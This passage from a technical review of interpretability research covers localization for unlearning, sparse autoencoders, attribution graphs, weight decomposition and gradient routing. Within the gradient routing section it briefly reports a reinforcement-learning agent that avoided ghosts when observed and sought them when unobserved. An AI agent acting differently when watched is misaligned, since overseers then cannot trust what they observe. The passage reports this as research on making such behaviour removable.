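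Such findings leave open whether localization is useless or the methods point to the wrong weights. Checking one localization method against another can't settle this, since both could be wrong. Boglioni and colleagues therefore chose where the knowledge would be stored before training. They took two OLMo language models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and randomly selected 1,200 fictional people from PANORAMA, a dataset of synthetic personal details. They divided these people into six groups and assigned weights to each group. When a training example concerned someone in a group, only that group's weights could change, a technique called gradient masking. Ordinary text could change all the weights.

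The eligible weights were all those outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. The researchers assigned each group its own 5 per cent of these weights, picked individually at random. With 1 or 2 per cent, neither model memorised enough to be useful. Even with 5 per cent, the models memorised less than they did when all the weights could change.

The task was to erase the data of three groups and keep the data of the other three. Localization precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the erased groups' share scores higher than one chosen at random from elsewhere. The score measures, for example, how far unlearning moved the weight, or whether it reversed the change made when the model learned the data. A method that ignores location has a precision of 0.5. The researchers calculated several such scores and, for each method, reported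 the precision from the most favourable one.

They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits a few early and middle MLP layers. MemFlex chooses modules where the gradients for the data to erase and the data to keep point in different directions. SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, without localizing them. For comparison, they included an "oracle" that could change only the weights at the true location. The table shows the results for email addresses.

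| Method | Precision, 1B model | Erased text still reproduced, 1B and 7B | Kept text still reproduced, 1B and 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% and 37.1% | 58.8% and 69.2% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% and 1.6% | 98.0% and 100% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% and 9.8% | 100% and 100% |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% and 1.6% | 100% and 100% |

On the 7B model, MemFlex matched the oracle on both measures of reproduced text, although its precision there was also 0.500. A model can therefore stop giving an answer even when unlearning did not favor the weights in which the answer was learned. MemFlex was less successful than it appears in the table, because the probability the model gave to the answers it was meant to keep fell almost to zero. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for the oracle.

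The erased data could also resurface after further training. Email addresses resurfaced least with the oracle. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO prevented this as well as the oracle did.

The precision figures partly reflect how the weights were chosen. Each group's weights are scattered at random, so every layer contains about the same share of them, and a method that selects whole layers or modules will score close to 0.5 whichever ones it selects. Boglioni and colleagues also calculated precision within the modules that AlphaEdit and MemFlex could edit and found no improvement, so these methods don't find the right weights inside a module either. Ordinary training may not scatter knowledge this way, so the choice of layer could be more informative in a normal model.

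The oracle's results are also hard to attribute to location alone. It used a different training objective from the other methods, and the comparison lacks controls that apply the oracle's objective to all the weights or to a random set of equal size. The design also helps the oracle by keeping the two sets of personal data in separate weights, which there is no reason to expect in an ordinary model.

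### Knowing the site and choosing the edit

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing where a fact is stored shows where to erase it. They trained invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B either by changing some of its original weights or by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves those weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. A localization score distinguished the two storage sites almost perfectly, with an accuracy of 0.981 on the same scale as LACUNA's precision.

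The researchers then tried to erase each of 36 facts by each route, with about 6 million trainable numbers either way. The route that had stored the fact was better at erasing it in only 17 cases, about as many as expected by chance. LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts.

That second figure largely explains the first. If each route had stored half of the facts and LoRA always worked better, the two would agree exactly half the time. The experiment therefore shows that one tool's advantage over another can outweigh any benefit of editing at the storage site, but not that the site makes no difference when the tool stays the same.

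Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of the update itself. For each group of weights, they estimate how much a small step would improve forgetting (*F*), damage knowledge the model should keep (*R*), damage other protected behaviour (*P*) and disturb neutral behaviour (*N*). The score is

(*F* − max(*R*, *P*, 0)) / (|*N*| + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A group with *F* = 0.8, *R* = 0.7, *P* = 0 and *N* = 0.3 scores about 0.33, while one with *F* = 0.5, *R* = 0.1, *P* = 0.2 and *N* = 0.3 scores about 1. The first group has more influence on the unwanted fact, but the second is the better place to edit.

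The best weights to change also depend on how one trains the model to forget. Under two similar objectives, NPO and SimNPO, the score selected sets of weights that overlapped by only about a quarter. Of the ten selection methods the researchers compared on LACUNA, the one that ranked first under NPO ranked eighth under SimNPO. Under both objectives, choosing weights by where the data seemed to be stored worked better than random choice on LACUNA, but worse on another test, adapted from a set of questions about invented authors.

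Their own method isn't a general solution. It had the highest average in all six of its direct comparisons under the NPO and SimNPO objectives, but under a third objective, five of the eight methods compared with it had higher averages. Most of that gap came from the results on birth cities.

### Parts that move during training

Researchers localize knowledge in a model before editing it, but editing by fine-tuning changes the model over many steps. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the circuits for several tasks while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They measured how much each connection's effect on the output had changed since fine-tuning began. The circuits changed even for tasks the models already did well, and connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLP blocks.

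Some of this movement may be noise. Makou and colleagues found in the Pythia models that two searches can return different circuits even when the model has not changed. Chen and colleagues measured stability by comparing circuits derived from different samples of examples on the same weights, and attention was less stable on this measure too. They interpret low stability as a sign that the model is still refining a mechanism, but a less reliable search would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how much the measured circuit changes without any training.

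They also tested whether the initial circuit was useful for choosing which weights to train. In Mistral-7B, they compared fine-tuning all the weights, only the 800 weight matrices in the circuit, and 800 matrices chosen at random with the same mix of attention and MLP. On arithmetic, training only the circuit worked better than training everything but no better than training the random set, so the benefit apparently came from changing fewer weights.

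Training the components of the circuit found after unrestricted fine-tuning worked better than training those of the initial circuit, both for arithmetic and for the other task the model was supposed to keep. This isn't practical, because the unrestricted fine-tuning has to be finished before anyone knows which components to train. But it suggests that a good set of components existed and that the initial circuit missed part of it.

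Chen and colleagues argue that localization seems useful in editing and unlearning because those tasks mostly involve factual knowledge in MLP blocks, which move less. Their direct evidence is thin. When they erased biological knowledge, localized training had a forgetting score of 0.736, compared with 0.716 for random selection. For continuing repeated patterns, a task that relies mainly on attention, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952. The advantage is larger for knowledge, as they predict, but it is still only 0.02.

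Shifts in which weights are best to change may also matter less over a short run of unlearning. Qian and colleagues let their method replace up to a tenth of its chosen weights late in training if a short trial suggested this would help. On LACUNA, the average gain was 0.002 on a score of about 6 under NPO, and 0.16 on a score of about 103 under the third objective. Either the best set of weights had hardly changed, or replacing a tenth of the chosen weights was too small a correction.

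### Editing where the model looks up a fact

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for localization. It distinguishes the parts that look up a fact from the parts that turn it into an answer. Methods such as Causal Tracing measure a part's effect on the final output, so Guo's team expected them to tend to select the parts that produce the answer. Editing those parts might stop a model from completing a sentence with "baseball" without removing the information that a particular athlete plays it.

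To find the MLP blocks that retrieve an athlete's sport, the researchers trained probes to predict the sport from the activations after each layer of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They selected the blocks in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. For the more varied facts in CounterFact, they first used patching to find the parts that write the answer directly to the output, then looked for the MLP blocks that contribute most to the answer through those parts.

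Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected parts so that the model would assign athletes a new sport, while also training on other facts and ordinary text to limit side effects. They compared this with fine-tuning parts chosen by Causal Tracing or at random, with the same number of trainable weights, and with training the whole model. The edits to the lookup carried over best to multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the editing. Accuracy in choosing the edited athletes' new sport was more than 40 percentage points higher than with any other selection.

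The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten information returned after edits guided by Causal Tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup. The test was informative on only one task, because on the others the facts came back too easily or hardly at all, whichever parts the researchers had edited. For example, when they changed the sport of every basketball player, most choices of which parts to edit did about equally well.

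Guo and colleagues say these results qualify Hase's, and the two sets of results are compatible. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing predicts the best layer for each fact, and they judged edits mainly by whether the new answer appeared. Rewording the prompt made the test harder, but the task was still to complete a sentence. Guo's team chose one set of layers for all the athletes and looked for the old answer in other ways.

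### Overriding a fact or removing it

An edit can change a model's answers to every form of question even if it isn't made where the fact was stored. Suppose a model looks up an athlete's sport in its early layers, then uses some heads to complete sentences and others to answer multiple-choice questions. An edit to the sentence heads changes only the sentence completions, but an edit after the lookup and before the two routes separate can change both kinds of answer. It could do this by adding a signal strong enough to outweigh the original one.

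A successful edit by itself therefore shows only that a fact can be overridden at that location. To learn where the fact was stored, researchers also need to check whether the same edit works less well elsewhere and whether the old information is still in the model. ROME fails the first test because it could rewrite answers at almost every layer. Edits to the lookup do better on both tests. When Guo and colleagues used probes to look for the edited athletes' original sports, they could still read them almost perfectly in the early layers after edits guided by Causal Tracing, but much less well after edits to the lookup. A linear probe can miss information stored in another form, so this result is evidence that the lookup edits removed the original sport, but it isn't proof.

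How much this matters depends on the purpose of the edit. Someone who wants a model to name a country's new president needs only a reliable way to override the old answer, and can choose the layer by trying several. But if the goal is to delete a phone number, the editor needs to know whether the model still stores it, which it may do even if it doesn't give the number when asked.

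## Experiments that replace neurons with learned units

Most of the parts that researchers remove, swap or edit are weights, neurons, heads and layers, which come with the architecture. A computation that involves hundreds of these parts may involve only a few units of another kind. In the earlier example of two neurons with activations *s* + *t* and *s* − *t*, each neuron mixes two properties, but a unit that took half their sum would respond to *s* alone. Nobody has a list of the properties a language model represents, so researchers look for such units by training a second network.

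The hypothesis is that a few of the new units are enough to describe what the model is doing at any moment, and that the model itself uses those units. The first part can be true without the second. For example, a dictionary with a separate unit for every sentence ever written would need only one active unit at a time, but it wouldn't explain how the model works.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

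A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation vector *x* into a longer list *f*, and a decoder turns *f* back into an approximation *x̂*:

*f* = σ(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc), *x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec.

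Each entry of *f* is a learned unit, called a latent, and the function σ sets most of the entries to zero. Every latent has its own direction in the decoder, so *x̂* is a constant plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ*S*(*f*),

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and *S* penalises activity in the latents, for example by adding up their strengths. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the *k* strongest latents.

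The earlier triangle, with three features in two neurons, shows the effect of the penalty. One dictionary has a latent for each feature direction. Another has four latents, for the positive and negative directions of each neuron. Both can reconstruct feature B perfectly. The first uses one latent of strength 1, so its penalty is 0.1 if λ is 0.1. The second uses two latents, of strengths 0.5 and 0.87, so its penalty is 0.137. The penalty is therefore lower when the latents match the feature directions.

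In practice the dictionaries are much larger. Leask and colleagues used autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small. Only about 35 to 44 latents were active on a typical token, whatever the dictionary's size.

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model but not how the next block processes them. A transcoder has the same design, except that it takes the input of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output, so it can replace the block. Even a perfect transcoder would only show that its few latents can produce the block's output, because the block itself uses other weights and a different non-linear function.

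### Readable latents and random ones

The main evidence for these units is that people can understand many of them. In small transformers, early autoencoders learned latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and later teams trained autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Latents can also change what a model does. Ku and colleagues cite work in which switching on particular latents produced behaviour such as honesty or role-playing.

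Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether results of this kind show that training has found the model's own features. They compared ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with three kinds that could learn only part of what an autoencoder normally learns:

- The decoder directions stayed at their random starting values.
- The decoder directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting values was at least 0.8.
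- The encoder weights stayed random, so that chance largely determined which text activated each latent.

To score how understandable a latent is, one language model wrote a description of it and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary latents scored 0.90 on average, and those that stayed near random directions scored 0.88.

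In a second test, the researchers edited facts such as "Paris is in France" by replacing some of the latents active on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's output for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French. Ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and the near-random ones scored up to 0.78.

The name "near random" understates how much that baseline's latents could learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, while two random directions in a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The completely fixed directions did worse, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing. In another comparison, they explained 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, while the near-random autoencoder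 explained 79 per cent and an ordinary one explained 85 per cent.

Fixed random directions did match ordinary ones on one test, with an accuracy of 0.70 for both. The test picks the single latent that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one is likely to fit by chance, so a latent that predicts sentiment is weak evidence that the model has a sentiment unit. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and leave open whether autoencoders can find real features.

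They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variation. The fourth type, which keeps exactly the *k* strongest latents, recovered 43 per cent in this case and 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its units don't match the true features.

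Korznikov and colleagues say that a more realistic test would only be harder. That isn't certain, because their artificial space is very crowded. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, interference is typically almost half as large as the signal. With 160 features active in 2,304 dimensions, as in one of their settings for Gemma, interference would be about a quarter as large as the signal.

### Different runs and different sizes

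If an autoencoder finds the model's own units, two training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

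In Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of about 33,000 latents were shared, compared with 30 per cent of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in one run had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to understand, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

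Runs may find different features because a model has more features than any autoencoder has latents, so each run finds a different sample of real ones. If the samples were random, larger dictionaries should overlap more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlapped less. The explanation could still hold if all runs find the same common features first and then add different rare ones. Some of the instability comes from the method, since types of autoencoder trained with a penalty on the latents' total strength agreed more across runs than the type that keeps the *k* strongest, and longer training also increased agreement.

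The size of an autoencoder's dictionary affects which units it learns, as well as how many. Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction because it had no similar latent. For instance, an autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which the 768-latent version lacked. Other latents duplicated existing ones and made the reconstruction worse unless the researchers removed the ones they duplicated.

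A broad latent often splits into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Latents can also merge. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can have six latents, one for each property, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and describe a blue square with a single latent. The penalty on activity favours the nine, although they contain no new information. The six latents describe the model better if it computes colour and shape separately.

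To see whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first one with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder approximated each direction with about four of its 2,304 units. The latent for Albert Einstein split into units for science, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words beginning with E. The decomposition explained 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. This shows that many latents are partly compounds, but with almost half of the variation unexplained, one can't treat the smaller units as the true atoms either.

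### What the latents leave out

All these dictionaries also miss part of the activations, and the missing part can matter a great deal. When researchers replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as it had after about 10 per cent of its training computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure, but also gives an example of how a small increase in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training computation, because late training improves a model slowly. In the paper's own small model, a loss only 5 per cent above the final one corresponded to 27 per cent of the training computation.

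Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used a linear formula to predict about half of the error vector, and over 90 per cent of its size, from the original activations, so the error isn't random noise. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. Adding latents may therefore not be enough to capture what is missing. If a behaviour depends on the error, an explanation in terms of latents can be wrong even if every latent in it is easy to understand.

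### Tracing an answer in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced the MLP blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company sold to the public, with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's latents reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the answer.

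In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, while the word "capital" activated latents that promote the names of capitals. Together these produced "Austin". A second path ran directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the intermediate step, the researchers replaced the Texas pattern in the original model with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

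This is stronger evidence than a readable label, because the intervention changed an intermediate value and the rest of the model computed a new answer from it. It shows that the pattern as a whole acts as "Texas" in this task, but not that each latent is a separate part of the model, because the researchers grouped several similar latents and changed them together.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The graphs take the attention pattern from the original run, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. They can therefore leave out the most interesting step of a behaviour that depends mainly on the choice of where to attend, as the indirect object task does in GPT-2 small. They also include the transcoder's errors as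 extra, unexplained nodes.

### Concepts that the model can put into words

A newer method starts from a model's possible outputs. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output number changes as each input number changes. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Averaging helps because a pattern might promote the word "France" in one prompt by accident, so a pattern that promotes it across many contexts is a better candidate for a representation of France.

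The patterns found this way make up what Gurnee's team calls the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places it in a band of intermediate layers. The researchers compare it with the global workspace, a neuroscientific theory in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically.

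The post *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)* summarises two results that bear on whether Claude uses these patterns. First, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it for different tasks, such as naming the capital, the currency or the continent. Second, when the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. Speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts apparently don't depend on the J-space. By this account, it is not involved in most of what the model does.

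The patterns are also smaller in magnitude than the model's other representations, so removing them is less likely to have done harm just by taking away much of the signal. But the result is only half of a double dissociation, and deliberate reasoning may simply be easier to disrupt than grammar. The lens also finds patterns through their effect on words, so it would miss a computation that has no consistent effect on which words the model later produces.

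### Decomposing the weights

Latents describe activations, but the weights do the computing. A third group of methods therefore splits the weights themselves into parts. In the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, called VPD, each weight matrix is approximately a sum of simple matrices:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term, or subcomponent, measures how far the incoming activation extends along one direction, *v*, and outputs a vector along another direction, *u*, scaled by that amount. A remainder term makes the sum equal the original matrix exactly. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent features in superposition.

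An exact sum alone would not identify the parts. For example, the matrix that leaves every vector in a plane unchanged is the sum of one term for the horizontal direction and one for the vertical, but any other pair of perpendicular directions gives the same matrix. VPD chooses among such sums by requiring that the model need few subcomponents on any one input:

1. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in the text, on a scale from 0 to 1.
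2. Training pushes these estimates down, so that as few subcomponents as possible count as important.
3. The method removes unimportant subcomponents, wholly or partly, in many combinations. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser searches for others that do the most harm. The output should hardly change.

Trying many combinations in the third step detects subcomponents that cancel each other. These can seem to have no effect if the method only ever removes them together.

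Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position. Most subcomponents in the attention layers spanned several heads, which suggests that heads are often the wrong units for a circuit. One subcomponent responds to certain forms of "to be" and interacts with others to detect phrases such as "it is", which no single head does alone.

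The decomposition doesn't yet reproduce the model very well. The table shows the decomposition's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and the share of the original training computation the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
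| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The decomposition also fails when the search for harmful combinations runs for longer. The difference between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, on a standard scale where 0 means identical. Some supposedly unimportant subcomponents must therefore matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would be undesirable, but they accept that the decomposition is not robust at this level. They also noticed signs that some subcomponents take part in two unrelated computations, so the decomposition has not entirely solved the problem of parts with several jobs.

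VPD achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active units than transcoders did when each method had its usual training objective, but this advantage disappeared when the objectives matched. An engineer can also edit the subcomponents directly. The researchers edited them by hand to change part of how the model predicts emotions.

Other teams have tried larger models, but with a narrower scope. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, split each matrix into two that are mostly zeros, so that each unit reads from and writes to only a few places. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, but only one in their largest model, Qwen3.5-27B. In their single-matrix tests, the original form of VPD didn't reproduce the model's predictions closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits. *Weights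 Read and Write Features* (2026) tests another weight decomposition on models of up to 8 billion parameters and also reports better scores than VPD's. The developers of the rival methods made these comparisons themselves, and nobody has yet decomposed all the weights of a model close in size to those people use every day.

### Geometry across many units

All of these methods still look for separate parts. The population view, which neuroscientists developed for brains, holds that researchers should instead study the arrangement of activity patterns across many units. Ku and colleagues argue that focusing on small circuits can obscure this arrangement. They point to work that found syntax, places, dates and repeating cycles in the joint activity of a model's units.

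A list of parts can omit how the parts are related. For example, Leask and colleagues mention a cluster of latents in GPT-2 whose reconstructions of weekday names form a circle. If the days are evenly spaced around it, "two days later" is a turn of two sevenths of a circle, or about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. A dictionary with one latent per day could describe every point on the circle and still omit the order of the days. Showing that the model uses the circle to count days takes more than finding it. It requires an intervention, such as turning the activation by one seventh of a circle and checking whether the answer moves forward by a day.

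Rotating all the vectors in a network's residual stream also preserves their geometry. Each entry becomes a mixture of the old entries, but the distances and angles between activation patterns stay the same. If the weights that read and write the stream are adjusted to match, and the model's normalisation allows it, the outputs stay the same too. There is then no more reason to treat the individual entries as the stream's parts than to treat other directions that way. MLP neurons are different because each applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so a rotation that mixed neurons before that step would generally change what the network computes.

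Researchers disagree about whether a direction counts as a physical part. Ku and colleagues list sparse autoencoders and the geometry of representations among implementation-level tools, but He and colleagues place sparse autoencoders at the algorithmic level, along with representation engineering, which reads and edits concepts in a model's activations.

By Marr's test, a procedure should survive a change of device. Two separately trained models may both represent "Texas" as a step between Dallas and Austin, but along quite different directions. The step belongs to the algorithm because both models share it. The direction is a list of numbers that an experimenter can use to make an exact change to one model's activations, so it belongs to the implementation. A subcomponent of the weights has a similar status. A transcoder's latent is further removed from the original model's implementation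 because it is part of the substitute network, and only an intervention on the original model can show that something there plays the same role.

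## Networks trained so that functions have a known place

Almost every experiment so far started from a finished network and looked for the parts responsible for a given function. Researchers can also choose the parts before training, train the network to learn a function there, and then delete those parts to see whether the function disappears. Boglioni and colleagues did this in LACUNA to test localization methods, and others do it to build models from which they can remove knowledge cleanly. Unlike in a search, the researchers know the intended location from the start, so whatever remains of the function after the deletion shows how much of it the network learned elsewhere.

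### Gradient routing

Training alternates between two passes. The forward pass computes the network's output for an example. The backward pass computes the gradients, which give the effect of a small change in each weight on the error, and the training procedure uses them to adjust the weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed only the backward pass:

1. Label some of the training data, such as stories about forests.
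2. Choose the part of the network that should learn from the labelled data.
3. Run the forward pass as usual, with the whole network taking part.
4. In the backward pass, multiply the gradients by a mask, typically 1 for the chosen part and 0 elsewhere, so that the example mainly changes the chosen part.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two weights, *w₁* + *w₂*. Both start at 0, and the right output is 1. Their gradients are equal, so ordinary training raises both weights to 0.5, and deleting either one halves the output. If the gradients are instead multiplied by a mask of 1 for *w₁* and 0 for *w₂*, training raises *w₁* to 1 and leaves *w₂* at 0. The output is still right, but *w₁* is now solely responsible for it, so deleting *w₁* removes the whole output and deleting *w₂* changes nothing.

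Cloud and colleagues first tested routing on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to half of these numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other half. To check whether the half meant for 5 to 9 also held information about the other digits, they trained a separate decoder that received only that half. It reconstructed 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. An ordinary network doesn't separate the digits this way. Even when trained on only one of the two sets, it learns a code that also works well for the other.

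In language models, routing also affected words that nobody had labelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed the gradients for the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, the output words most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Adding a number to the entry made the model write about California.

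They call this effect absorption. They attribute it to useful units that the labelled examples create in the chosen region, which also help with related unlabelled examples. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it learns less about the subject. In the two-weight network, once *w₁* has reached 1, an unlabelled example produces no error and leaves *w₂* at 0.

### Deleting the chosen region

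To remove knowledge of a subject, Cloud and colleagues add new neurons to some layers, route what the model learns about that subject to them during training, then delete them and briefly retrain the model on other text. They tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove what it learned from the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland.

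When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more than data filtering did. Filtering trains a new model without the labelled stories, but that model still learns from the unlabelled ones. When all of them were labelled, filtering was the hardest method to undo by retraining. Routing also made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

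The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so deletion alone was not selective. They then trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text and retrained it on two biology documents. After this, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and only 0.03 above on ordinary text. The biology figure barely changed when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had become worse at predicting more than those words. But this training used much more ordinary text than biology, which may account for part of the difference.

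Routing can separate behaviours as well as knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a small grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to reach the diamond, but could see which square it reached in only some of the episodes. When they trained it with rewards alone, it learned to avoid ghosts while observed and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise. With routing, diamond episodes trained one module and ghost episodes another, so the researchers could switch off the ghost module after training. With 5 per cent of the squares under observation, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with 30 per cent. The environment was very simple, and the approach works only if the agent still behaves sensibly with a module switched off.

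### Selective gradient masking

If the chosen region is always active during training, the model may depend on it for other things. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with selective gradient masking, which changes the forward pass as well as the gradients. The method reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the subject to be removed, and divides the training text into three groups.

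| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

The text in the middle row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later should do less harm. Cloud's team also used masks that blocked gradients as they passed back through activations, which disturbed learning in other parts of the network and still let the labelled text change some weights outside the chosen region. Shilov's team instead calculated every gradient normally and then discarded those for the weights that should not change.

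They first removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same text, the leakage would be 100 per cent by definition.

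Shilov and colleagues also checked for absorption directly by measuring how much each kind of text would change each weight if nothing were masked. Spanish text produced much larger updates to the reserved weights than English text did, but both languages produced updates of similar size to the other weights. The small leakage must therefore depend on something besides the size of the updates, perhaps their direction.

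In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, using labels from an automatic classifier. They compared it with models trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows the share of an ordinary model's training computation needed to match each model's loss, so a low figure for biology means strong forgetting.

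| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

Masking removed the most knowledge of biology and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Its performance on general subjects fell by the equivalent of about 5 per cent of the training computation (Shilov and colleagues also give the figure as 6 per cent). The gap is larger in comparison with filtering, because the filtered models used the computation they saved to train on other articles. All three methods removed most of the knowledge of biology, so this test doesn't show a large practical advantage for masking.

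Relearning is a better test of whether the deletion removed the knowledge or only hid it. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on biology text until it matched an ordinary model. They had used a method called RMU to suppress one model's biology knowledge after training, and that model needed 13 million tokens. The masked model needed 92 million, as many as the strictly filtered model, which had never seen the biology articles. Most of what the masked model had learned about biology must therefore have been in the reserved weights.

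Before the deletion, however, the masked model was already poor at biology, doing only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the computation. One head and 64 neurons per layer were apparently too few to learn the subject efficiently when the labelled articles could not update the other weights. Less strict masks considerably improved the model's knowledge of biology, and deletion still removed a lot of it.

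### Transformers with few connections

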